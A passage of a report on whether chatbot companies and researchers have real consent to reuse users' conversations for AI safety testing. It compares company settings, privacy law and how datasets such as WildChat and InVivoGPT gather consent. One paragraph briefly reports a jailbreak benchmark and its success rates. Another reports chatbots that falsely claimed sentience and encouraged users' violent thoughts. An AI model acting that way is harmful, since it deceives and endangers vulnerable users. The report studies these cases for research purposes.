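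The sample is also narrow. It came from an online panel of US residents and had higher proportions of men, Democrats and college graduates than the country as a whole. The user population has also changed since then. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The newer users may not share the expectations of the earlier ones.

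### What people do when someone asks

People's stated views on privacy don't reliably predict their behaviour. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their personal finances. Researchers often call this a privacy paradox, but the views and behaviour may not conflict much here, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash wants an answer and hasn't thereby agreed to let anyone else read the question.

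Better evidence comes from people who knowingly hand over their chats. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses 138,231 conversations from 300 users who gave explicit consent and donated their ChatGPT histories. Each user received $5 for the conversations, or about a cent per conversation. This shows that some people will share a great deal for little money when researchers ask them directly, but not how common such people are, because the sample includes only those who agreed.

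In January and February 2026, Wildemann and Ambach had Swiss residents ask a chatbot two or three questions about upcoming ballot initiatives, then asked them whether they would donate the anonymised chats to train an open-source Swiss model. Of the 205 participants in the analysis, 91.7% agreed. Participants learned only afterwards that the donation was simulated and that the researchers had kept no chats. In their written explanations, they often described donating as a way to improve AI tools, support democracy or help research.

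Some participants saw a label describing the model and its data protection, some saw a dashboard for setting limits on use, and some saw both. Neither feature detectably changed the donation rate, which was already too high to rise much. But people who had the dashboard used it to restrict what they gave, and a yes-or-no question would not have recorded those limits. They could choose, for example, between sharing only topics and full conversations, between research and commercial use, and between storage periods.

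The Swiss result qualifies Tran and colleagues' finding, since a public purpose seems to have mattered a lot when people were making an actual decision. But the conditions were unusually favourable. About half the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, the project was non-commercial, and the chats were short responses to a set task. It is easier to agree to share two questions about a referendum than a conversation like Marta's about Tom.

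Many users of commercial chatbots don't know how companies may use their conversations. In a 2026 DuckDuckGo poll reported by CyberInsider, 53% of respondents did not know or were unsure whether companies may use conversations for training. The poll also covered five other practices, including whether human reviewers can see chats, and 43% were unaware of all six. After hearing how companies may handle chat data, 58% expressed discomfort. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and benefits from such results, so the discomfort figure warrants some caution, but the lack of awareness fits long-standing research on unread policies.

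### Is safety testing a good enough reason?

The argument for weaker consent is that a test that catches a model encouraging self-harm protects millions of people who contributed nothing to it. Each user's chat adds almost nothing to the result, so few users have a reason to study a consent form, and a sample of only those who agree can give the wrong failure rate. If asking everyone individually leads to worse tests, the users who refuse or never answer may be among those harmed.

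Contextual integrity allows for this argument. Nissenbaum holds that the purposes of a setting sometimes outweigh the preferences of the person the information is about. In her example, doctors share health information with public health officials so that they can trace a toxic chemical or contain a disease, even if individual patients would rather keep their records private. By analogy, an AI company might clearly tell users that it tests new models on their chats, without asking each of them for permission.

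A good purpose may justify acting without a user's permission, but it doesn't amount to permission. European law treats consent and legitimate interest as separate lawful bases. A company that relies on consent has to show that users understood and agreed. If it relies on the public good instead, it should have to show that the test needs real chats, that it uses no more of them than necessary, and that the benefit outweighs the intrusion. Describing an unread clause as consent lets the company avoid showing either.

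The public-good argument is strongest for a company that automatically replays recent chats to estimate how often a new model will fail, because that rate is hard to measure any other way. The argument is much weaker for publishing Marta's conversation, because anyone can download a benchmark, whereas public health officials are a limited group with a defined job. Outside researchers can also already do some of the same work with WildChat.

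Weak consent could also damage the public good it is meant to serve. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers others as well as themselves. If chatbot users react the same way, Marta would not mention her sister, the chatbot would give her worse advice, and testers would lose the kind of conversation where they most need to see how a model behaves.

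Testers may also lose less data by asking for consent than the argument assumes. A commercial company shouldn't expect nine in ten users to agree, as they did in Switzerland, but it could at least ask about safety testing separately from advertising and product improvement, so that users willing to help with safety testing wouldn't have to accept the other two uses.

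## What do AI companies' settings allow them to do with users' chats?

Commercial chatbots rarely ask users separately about safety testing. Most offer a single setting, labelled with a phrase such as "improve the model", and the company decides whether it is on by default. What a company may do with a chat like Marta's depends largely on that default and on what the company counts as "training" or "improvement".

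### What six companies do by default

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the terms of six US developers. They collected the May 2025 versions of 28 documents by following links from each main privacy policy and opening an account with each chatbot to find the notices shown to users. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents. In nearly every case, the team found that a help page or secondary policy described practices the main policy left out. Most companies email users about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary ones.

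The table gives their findings, updated for Anthropic's change of policy later that year.

| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Offers a way to refuse | Keeps chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently | None stated | Indefinitely | Unclear |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Yes | Five years with permission, otherwise 30 days | Does not accept them |
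| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default | Trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | None stated | Indefinitely | Accepts teenagers, with no separate rule on training |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | For a limited time | Accepts teenagers but does not train on their chats |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely | Accepts teenagers, with no separate rule on training |

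Some of these entries rest on thin evidence. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the Nova chat window about using interactions to improve services, "including AI models". They also contradict themselves twice. They write that Google, like Meta, offers no clear way to refuse, but their summary table lists one for Google. They also write that Amazon accepts users from the age of 13, but the table lists it as not accepting them. The retention column also needs qualifying, because all six companies appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

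These permissions can also let people read users' chats. Google and OpenAI both disclosed that human reviewers may read chats for model training. Google asked users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which is little help to someone like Marta, who came to the chatbot because she had something painful to write. Google kept reviewed chats for three years by default, disconnected from the user's account, but this doesn't hide personal details in the text. King and colleagues cite press interviews with contractors on Meta's chatbot, who routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

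Of the policies in the study, only Microsoft's described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. By August 2025, OpenAI (2025) also said that before using conversations to improve its models, it separates them from user accounts and filters out identifying information.

### Anthropic's move from opt-in to opt-out

Until 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the six companies with an opt-in rule. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* allowed it to train on a chat only if the user had opted in or submitted the chat as feedback, or if its safety systems had flagged the chat.

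In August 2025, Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). New users would choose during sign-up whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users saw a pop-up with an "Accept" button and a training switch that was already on. The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* (2025) reported that they had until 28 September to respond, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, they had to accept the new terms and select a training setting to keep using Claude, but they could refuse training.

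Anthropic presented the change to Claude.ai's data terms as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, described it in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly right. Users had to answer the question, which most companies don't require, but anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading had allowed training on their chats.

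The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, but the data that Anthropic may use includes the entire related conversation, according to *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). So if Marta had written to Claude about Tom in the spring of 2025 and returned to the same chat in November with another question, the new terms would seem to cover the spring messages as well.

Permission also changed how long Anthropic keeps a chat, from 30 days to as much as five years. The 30-day figure applies only to chats that users delete, which Anthropic removes from its storage within that time, according to *How long do you store my data?* Anthropic sets no date for erasing chats that users leave in their history. The same page lists longer periods for several other cases.

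| What happens to the chat | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| The user deletes it | Up to 30 days |
| The user allows model improvement | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| The user rates a reply | 5 years |
| A safety system flags it as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and the safety scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic de-identifies it for research or statistics | Longer, with no stated limit |

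The last row matters most for benchmarks, because a de-identified chat in a research test set could outlast the five-year limit.

### Chats that a refusal does not cover

Even if a user has turned off training, Anthropic may store a whole conversation and use it for research and training if she presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. It first separates the feedback from her identity, and it does not combine it with her other chats. If Marta had refused training but pressed thumbs-down because she found it creepy when the chatbot called her a rare friend, she would have given Anthropic Tom's message along with her complaint. Anthropic has used feedback this way in its tests on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company has shortened the retention period, which was ten years according to an earlier statement, *Data input controls and audit*.

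The other exception covers chats that Anthropic's safety systems flag. Under the earlier opt-in policy, Anthropic could use these chats to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its rules. According to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company may now also use them to "advance our safety research", even if the user has turned the switch off. Alignment testers particularly want conversations about abuse, violence and self-harm, and filters for harmful content are likely to flag many of these. The exception may therefore cover a large share of the chats that would make the most useful test items.

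Users can also control how individual chats are used. Anthropic does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the main switch is on. In 2025, OpenAI and Google did not train on Temporary Chats, which OpenAI stored for 30 days and Google for three. These modes avoid one weakness of consent at sign-up, because Marta can decide when she knows what she is about to paste. But she has to remember to use one before she starts, when she is thinking about Tom.

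### Businesses get different terms

Companies reverse the default for paying organisations. In *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, OpenAI commits not to use business customers' data to improve its models unless those customers opt in. This covers ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Anthropic's 2025 change likewise did not apply to its commercial services. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which businesses get a protection by default that consumers must ask for or cannot get.

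OpenAI offers free usage to organisations that opt in to sharing data. An owner can share the organisation's evaluation data, meaning the tests it runs on OpenAI's platform, in return for up to seven free evaluation runs a week. Owners can separately share ordinary inputs and outputs, and some organisations that do so qualify for up to a million free tokens (word fragments) a day on larger models and up to ten million on smaller ones. ChatGPT's consumer setting offers no free usage in return for sharing. Its label, "Improve the model for everyone", presents sharing as a contribution to the common good.

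Here the organisation decides whether to opt in, and the people in the chats may never hear of it. If a small company built a writing assistant on the API and turned on sharing to save money, Marta's conversation could reach OpenAI even though she had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI requires the organisation to confirm that it has the necessary permissions and asks it not to share sensitive data. It is then up to the company whether to ask Marta.

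Business customers can also negotiate terms. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days on its most capable models, even for organisations whose contracts promised no retention. Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its staff cannot read the retained chats by default, and it logs every access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for any non-safety purpose. Taken literally, that promise allows safety testing, though Anthropic's stated aim was to catch misuse.

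Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, and Microsoft restricted its internal use. Anthropic reversed course less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It still applies the rule to organisations that it has not notified of an exemption. In November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Consumers have no comparable way to renegotiate.

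### Does refusing training also refuse testing?

The terms do not make clear whether a company will use a person's chats only to reply to that person once they turn off "training", though many users may well assume so.

OpenAI's practice suggests that opting out covers more than training. For Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people whose settings allowed model improvement, even though the method doesn't train a model. They excluded Temporary Chats and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's own staff. They also excluded chats with attachments, but only because their software couldn't handle them. For a separate experiment on coding agents, they used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees rather than customers.

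However, those were one study's eligibility rules, not a promise to users. The explanation beside OpenAI's switch, as King and colleagues quote it, mentions only training. They also quote a passage from OpenAI's privacy policy that lets the company use de-identified data "to conduct research" and makes no exception for people who have refused training.

Anthropic's wording is harder to interpret. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, compared Anthropic's privacy policy before and after 8 July 2026. The older version let users opt out of having their chats used to "train our models and improve our Services", while the newer one lets them opt out of use to "train and improve Anthropic AI models". Testing an unreleased model for flattery is a step towards improving it, so the opt-out arguably covers such tests. But both versions also list a separate purpose, to improve the services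 and conduct research "excluding model training", and an internal benchmark would fit this at least as well. Anthropic may use chats for this purpose on the basis of its legitimate interests, and the opt-out sentence does not refer to it.

On that second reading, Anthropic could test models on the chats of people who had refused training. Users can't tell from the policy whether it does. Anthropic's instructions for the switch don't help, because they explain its effect on training but don't mention testing. OpenAI is much clearer with organisations. It tells them that shared data will "measure model quality" and inform both "evaluation and training". It could easily put the same words beside the consumer switch.

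Some people who refuse to let a company train models on their chats might not mind it using the chats to test models. Privacy International's *Claude*, a guide to the chatbot's settings, recommends turning training off because models can reproduce personal data they have learned. Testing does not create that risk, although reviewers may still read the chats. But a company can't assume that a particular user would agree to testing, because it never asked her. Unless its terms clearly distinguish the two uses, it is fairer to treat a refusal of training as a refusal of testing too. Testing is still possible under this rule, which OpenAI followed in a study of 1.3 million conversations.

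### Should the switch start on or off?

Defaults matter because many people keep whatever setting they are given. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, and 82% remained donors when they had to opt out. King and colleagues expect defaults to be just as powerful for chat data, since users can't see where their data goes. They also object to the label "Improve the model for everyone" because they think it makes people feel guilty about refusing.

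The need for large samples to find rare failures is a weak argument for opt-out at the biggest companies. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025. If only 1% opted in and each contributed one conversation, OpenAI would have 7 million conversations, more than five times as many as Williams and colleagues used. A small developer with 100,000 users would get 1,000 conversations at the same rate, too few to find rare failures.

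A better argument for opt-out is that volunteers may differ from other users, and an opt-out rule keeps most indifferent or busy users in the sample. But it counts their inattention as permission. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in for training and to ensure that companies never enrol children by default. They doubt that users understand what they are agreeing to, since nobody can isolate the effect of one person's chats on a model.

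Instead of using either rule, companies can require users to choose without preselecting an answer. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 79% agreed to be organ donors when the form had no default, almost as many as under opt-out. Most of the Swiss participants also agreed to donate their chats when researchers asked them directly. In 2025, Anthropic required every existing user to answer. If it had left the switch unset, it could have learned how many users of a commercial chatbot would agree, and it might have lost fewer chats than it feared.

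### What the law requires

In the EU, a setting that is on by default does not count as consent. The GDPR's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes, and the EU's Court of Justice applied this to cookie boxes in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment. A company that uses chats unless users opt out therefore needs another lawful basis. King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interest. Under that basis, the setting gives users a way to object.

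The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how the "legitimate interests" basis applies to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A company must name a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against people's rights. The company fails the second step if a less intrusive method would work as well. The weighing depends partly on what people can reasonably expect, and the Board says a notice in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation. An automated replay of recent chats could plausibly pass this test, but a published benchmark would be harder to justify.

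The GDPR puts health information in a special category, along with details such as religion and sexual orientation. A company cannot rely on legitimate interest alone to use this information. It also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research with a basis in law. A company that samples chats at random will collect many like Marta's, and offering an opt-out switch does not meet this requirement.

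If testing counts as a new purpose, the company must also show that testing is compatible with the original purpose of answering the user. This depends on the link between the two purposes, the relationship between company and user, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as de-identification. An internal test on the company's own servers does fairly well on most of these. The law also treats scientific research as compatible if it has proper safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic added "scientific research" to its stated legal grounds for improving services, conducting research and training models. It is debatable whether a company's own pre-release testing counts as scientific research, since its main purpose is to decide whether to sell a product.

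The pending EU reform would strengthen the companies' claim to legitimate interest. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 also included an unconditional right to object. If that right survives, companies would have to offer an opt-out, but not an opt-in.

American law protects users less because the US has no general federal privacy statute. King and colleagues used California's Consumer Privacy Act as their standard because it is the strongest state law. It gives residents rights to see, correct and delete their data, to stop its sale or sharing, and to limit the use of sensitive information. It doesn't give them a general right to refuse the use of their data in a company's own training or testing. California's newer Training Data Transparency Act, which took effect in 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and defines training to include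 testing. King and colleagues expect little from it because the summaries can be very general and enforcement is weak.

### Changing the terms later

The main federal constraint in the United States is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data, such as AI training, could violate this ban, especially if the change applied to data they already held. The agency has also ordered three companies to delete the personal data they had misused and the algorithms they had built with it. When they wrote, King and colleagues knew of no such action against a large chatbot developer. European law similarly requires a company to inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose.

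Anthropic's 2025 change mostly meets these standards. The company notified users, gave them weeks to respond and left old chats alone unless someone reopened them. Its July 2026 revision meets them less clearly. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic summarised the main changes, including new details about connected apps and identity checks, but did not point out that the opt-out sentence no longer mentioned improving the services. The edit may have been just tidying, and the tracker ConductAtlas rated the whole revision neutral for users. ConductAtlas's *Change record* (2026) then logged another edit on 12 September that added 11 sentences. A user who wanted to know whether her opt-out still covered the same uses would have had to compare the versions line by line.

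## How have research datasets asked users for consent?

Academic researchers don't have a company's logs, so they get chats from the people who typed them. Some run a consent gateway, a free chatbot that people may use only after agreeing that the researchers can collect and publish their chats. Zhao and colleagues built WildChat this way. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar dataset from a site where people tried out and compared models. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents a browser plug-in that copies people's chats from other sites into a public dataset.

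Other researchers ask for conversations that already exist. In a data donation, a person exports their chat history and gives it to researchers, as 300 people did to create InVivoGPT, the dataset behind *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Researchers can also obtain histories through a company that recruits and pays the donors. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses histories obtained this way.

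| Dataset | When people agreed | What they received | What they could hold back | Who can read the chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Before typing | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Only what they did not type | The public |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Before typing | Free use of 25 models | Only what they did not type | The public |
| ShareLM plug-in | At installation, with a day to delete each chat | No payment | Any chat | The public |
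| InVivoGPT | After the chats | $5, or up to $12 with a survey and extra files | Any file except the conversations | The research team |
| Histories used by Wang and colleagues | After the chats | Payment | Their ChatGPT or Gemini history | Authorised researchers |

### WildChat's two screens

Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors could use both for free without an account. Ai2, the American research institute that publishes the dataset, describes the arrangement as free access in exchange for chat histories. The team suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

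Visitors first saw an agreement that allowed the researchers to collect their messages, the model's replies, and technical details about their device and connection. The researchers could use this data for research, to improve the service and to develop products. They could also publish it or share it with third parties, and keep it for as long as necessary. Visitors who accepted then saw a one-sentence pop-up asking them to agree that "my data may be published or shared", with "OK" and "Cancel" buttons. Only those who clicked "OK" could use the chatbot.

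The pop-up is the best feature of this design. Zhao and colleagues used it to ask about publication, the term that matters most to users, separately from the long agreement. They also asked as people entered the chatbot, whereas a company may rely on a choice someone made when opening an account a year earlier. If Marta had used this service, she would have had good reason to know that strangers might read her chat.

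Beyond that, she would have had to accept everything or leave, and she couldn't have kept one conversation private while sharing the rest. The phrase "as long as necessary" sets no date for deletion, and none of the agreement's four parts covers withdrawal. Without an account, she didn't have to give a name or an email address, but she also had no login to find her chats later.

The first full release covered April 2023 to the end of April 2024. It contained 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, although the paper elsewhere gives a total of 1,009,245. Zhao and colleagues planned to keep the service running and add new chats. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that a later release, WildChat-4.8M, has 4,743,336 conversations from about 2.6 million users. That release runs to July 2025, according to the description of *sharetrawl*, a newer chat dataset.

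### From a research demonstration to a company

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses. They took place between April and August 2023 on a site run by LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities. The site, like WildChat's, was free and required no registration. Visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. In the site's best-known feature, Chatbot Arena, the two models were anonymous. The team regularly published rankings of the models to keep people interested.

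Zheng and colleagues obtained consent through the site's terms of use, which every visitor had to accept. In a copy of the site's code that probably dates from after the data was collected, LMSYS reserves the right to distribute users' dialogue under a Creative Commons Attribution licence or a similar one. Such a licence lets anyone reuse a work for any purpose if they credit its source. Software developers would recognise the licence's name, but Marta might not realise that it lets other people publish her chat, which WildChat's pop-up stated in plain words.

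In 2024, the site was still a research project, and LMSYS (2024) planned to share chats with the companies whose models had answered them, and later with the public, after removing personal details. A company called Arena now runs the site and sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), browsing the site counts as accepting the terms. Users keep ownership of what they type but give Arena a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use it "for all legal purposes", including marketing. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company puts conversations into public research datasets and private evaluations with model makers. It removes identifying details first and does not release full conversation logs, but the public data includes the text of prompts.

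Arena's terms also prohibit users from entering medical or other sensitive personal information, or anything about an identifiable person without that person's permission. Marta's request would break both rules. If someone complains, Arena can point out that she should never have pasted the message. The rules protect Tom much less, because people hurrying to answer a sick friend are unlikely to have read them.

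### A day to change one's mind

The ShareLM plug-in is meant to give people more control without making them approve every chat. After installing it and accepting its terms, a user sees a banner on supported chatbot sites, such as ChatGPT, with a button to pause recording. The plug-in stores each conversation on the user's own computer for 24 hours, during which the user can reread, rate or delete it. The plug-in then sends whatever remains to a server, where software removes names, addresses and phone numbers. The team checks the data by hand before each release.

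In unusually frank terms of use, Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn users of their plug-in that what they type may identify them, even though the plug-in does not collect IP addresses. They also warn that although users can ask for published chats to be removed, somebody will very likely have downloaded a copy by then.

The delay addresses the main weakness of consent given before a chat. Marta could have decided that evening, knowing that the conversation contained Tom's message and her sister's death. But she would have had to remember to do so, because people opt in once by installing the plug-in and must then opt out of sharing each chat by deleting it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the design on ten people. Even in a trial set up for the purpose, only half of them used the window that lists recent chats, either to rate or to delete some. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also acknowledge that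 the plug-in still had few users.

### Donated and purchased histories

For InVivoGPT, researchers used the GDPR's right of access, which lets people obtain the personal data a company holds about them. They recruited ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and showed them how to request their data from OpenAI and upload it. The researchers explained the risks before participants gave explicit consent. They did not collect the file with each person's name, email address and phone number. They promised to store the chats on secure servers, not to share them with third parties, and to delete them within three years of the project's end.

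Participants received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey, $3 for other files such as uploaded images, and $1 each for their shared chats and their ratings of replies. Only the conversations were compulsory. Because each item was paid for separately, someone who wanted to keep private photographs out of the study lost $3, rather than the whole payment as they would have under a single fee for everything.

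People who donate their chat history know more about what they are sharing than WildChat's users did, because they have already had the conversations, but perhaps not much more. The average participant gave 461 conversations, some from years earlier. Few people would reread all of that for $5, and anyone who wanted to withhold one chat would first have to remember it.

Smaller studies have paid more. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 36 undergraduates with flyers on an American campus and paid them up to $20 for their ChatGPT histories. The students had about 45 chats each, so they could earn roughly forty times as much per conversation as the InVivoGPT donors.

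When researchers get chats through a data provider, the donors may not know who will study their conversations. Wang and colleagues at the British firm Stripe Partners used histories from 2,626 Americans who had joined a panel run by Measure Protocol. The donors chose to contribute their ChatGPT or Gemini histories "for research purposes" and were paid. The researchers saw only de-identified text, restricted access to it and reported aggregate results. The chats had already been used in an earlier study, whose dataset the team was extending. Two team members also read and labelled a sample of 4,000 conversation segments. The donors' consent is close to the broad consent in the American research rules, and its quality depends on how well the provider explains what "research" may include.

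### Logs from people whom chatbots had harmed

The conversations most useful to safety testers are often the hardest to ask for. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Some uploaded their logs through a survey in which every question was optional. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people with such experiences, which arranged for identifying details to be removed before the researchers saw them.

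The logs contain 391,562 messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. A random sample of chats might contain very few histories like these. InVivoGPT is large, but its chats come from only 300 people. If one user in a thousand had an experience like this, there would be about a 74% chance (0.999^300) that a random group of 300 people included none of those users.

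These donors chose to share their logs after the harm had happened, knowing why researchers wanted them. But every log shows signs of delusional thinking, which may make it harder to judge whether a donor was well enough to consent. One participant had died by suicide, so a relative presumably gave permission. Moore and colleagues de-identified the logs before analysis and will not release them in full. But they published a short description of each log, and readers might recognise the participants who had already spoken to journalists.

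Even a promise not to publish conversations does not settle which companies will process them. Moore and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to label the messages. The InVivoGPT team used OpenAI's GPT-4o and noted that participants had originally shared this information with models from the same family. That reasoning would not apply to a benchmark, which usually involves sending each conversation to models from several companies.

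### Conversations made for research

Researchers can avoid the problem of reuse by recruiting people to create new conversations. PRISM, a 2024 dataset led by Hannah Rose Kirk, contains conversations and preferences from people born in 75 countries who used 21 models, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues report. Recruited participants know before they type that they are producing research material. Researchers can also choose whom to recruit, while a free chatbot attracts whoever finds it.

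The disadvantage of recruiting participants is that people may write differently when they have no problem of their own to solve. User messages average about 296 tokens in WildChat and 33 in Open Assistant, a dataset of crowdsourced prompts. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as harmful and 0.53% in Open Assistant. The two projects differed in other ways, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap. But a paid participant seems unlikely to paste in a real message from a colleague with cancer, and a careful researcher would ask them not to.

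### Free access and payment as pressure

In research ethics, an offer becomes undue influence when it is attractive enough to make people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. WildChat's free access to GPT-4 was a real benefit in 2023, when OpenAI charged for it. But most people who declined WildChat's terms could still use the free version of ChatGPT, so they lost little.

About 30% of the IP addresses in the first WildChat release were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. For people there, a site that needed no account may have been one of the few easy ways to use the model. Clicking "OK" is weaker evidence of willingness when refusing means going without. Publishing chats may also be riskier for people living under governments that punish dissent. Zhao and colleagues did not cause this lack of access, and closing the service to these places would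 have left people there worse off. They could have let visitors use the chatbot without publishing their chats, but then they would have been paying for conversations they couldn't release.

The cash payments in these studies are small enough to raise less concern. Five dollars is unlikely to persuade someone who strongly objects to sharing several hundred conversations, and it might even be too little for such a rare dataset.

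### What people leave out when they know

*Bowling with ChatGPT* argues that WildChat's users may have changed their behaviour because they knew others would see their conversations. The researchers compared people who donated their conversations with 300 of WildChat's heaviest users. Everyone in both groups had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The donors' conversations had 6.0 turns on average and lasted 16.6 hours from start to finish, against 2.6 turns and 0.4 hours for the WildChat users. The donors' most common topics were health and finance.

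Caution about publication could explain part of this difference, but so could habit. The donors used their own ChatGPT accounts, which keep old chats and make them easy to return to. WildChat was a free site that many people probably used as a backup. About 95% of users in its larger release had only one conversation there.

Knowing about publication also did not make every user cautious. In the first WildChat release, at least one of two automated filters flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, and most of those flagged by OpenAI's filter were sexual. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid on a site with accounts. A gateway may therefore collect too many conversations from people testing a chatbot's limits and too few like Marta's, which is the more serious problem for a benchmark of emotional dependence.

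None of these methods produces a sample of ordinary users. WildChat drew heavily on people in IT and on readers of the Reddit forums where users had posted its address. Most visitors to the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers. Of the 300 InVivoGPT donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. Asking for consent only partly explains this, since a little-known website would attract unusual users whatever its consent terms.

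### Does "research" include a public safety benchmark?

WildChat's user agreement allows research, product development, publication and sharing with third parties, which is broad enough to cover publishing selected chats as a test for other companies' models. Users could still reasonably be surprised by that use. Someone who agrees to "research" might expect a study of what people ask chatbots, rather than a team picking out their conversation because they were lonely and the reply was manipulative, attaching a list of likely failures, and using it for years. The agreement also combined several purposes in one click. Under the GDPR, people should be able to consent to separate purposes separately where that is appropriate.

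How much a new use of their conversations would surprise people depends on why they were using the site. In the paper that introduced LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues made a small safety benchmark from 50 jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. They took the top five attempts from each of ten models and tested them on other models. The attacks succeeded against Meta's Llama 2 in 16% of cases and against Stanford's Alpaca in 74%. People who wrote jailbreaks on a site for comparing models have little reason to object to this use. The same dataset has 863 conversations that OpenAI's filter flagged for self-harm. Some of their writers may also have been testing the filter, but others may have been in trouble. All of these users accepted the same terms, which are a much better basis for reusing the jailbreaks than for publishing conversations from people in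 distress.

Arena's licence "for all legal purposes" covers benchmarks, but it also covers every other legal use, so it does not tell users which kinds of research to expect. The American rules require broad consent to include that information.

Participants in the donation studies had a better explanation and more protection, but the promises that made them willing to donate also rule out a public benchmark. The InVivoGPT team cannot publish its chats without breaking those promises. As a partial solution, Moore and colleagues suggest using what they learned from the logs to build simulated conversations for testing new models. A tester could write a long chat in which the user gradually comes to believe that the chatbot is conscious, without copying any donor's words. Such a test would lose some realism but would not expose anyone's conversation.

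If a benchmark needs the real text, a gateway could ask for consent a second time, after the chat. ShareLM already holds conversations on the user's computer for a day before anyone else receives them. A gateway could use a similar delay to show the user the finished conversation and ask whether researchers may publish it as a test for AI models, treating no reply as a refusal. Marta would then be deciding about a chat she had just read, with Tom's message in front of her. Many people would never reply, so the dataset would be smaller and probably less representative. But a benchmark like the one by Huang and colleagues publishes fewer than a thousand opening messages, so its builders may still get enough of them with a low response rate.

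## Does publishing a link to a chat permit others to build a dataset from it?

Researchers can get real conversations without running a chatbot or recruiting donors, because many people have already put theirs on the web. Most chatbots have a share button that turns a chat into a web page. Suppose Marta uses it to show her brother what the chatbot wrote after she mentioned their sister, and texts him the link. She chose to create the page, but with only her brother in mind. Anyone else who finds the address can read the page too, and a researcher can copy it into a dataset.

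### How a share link reaches strangers

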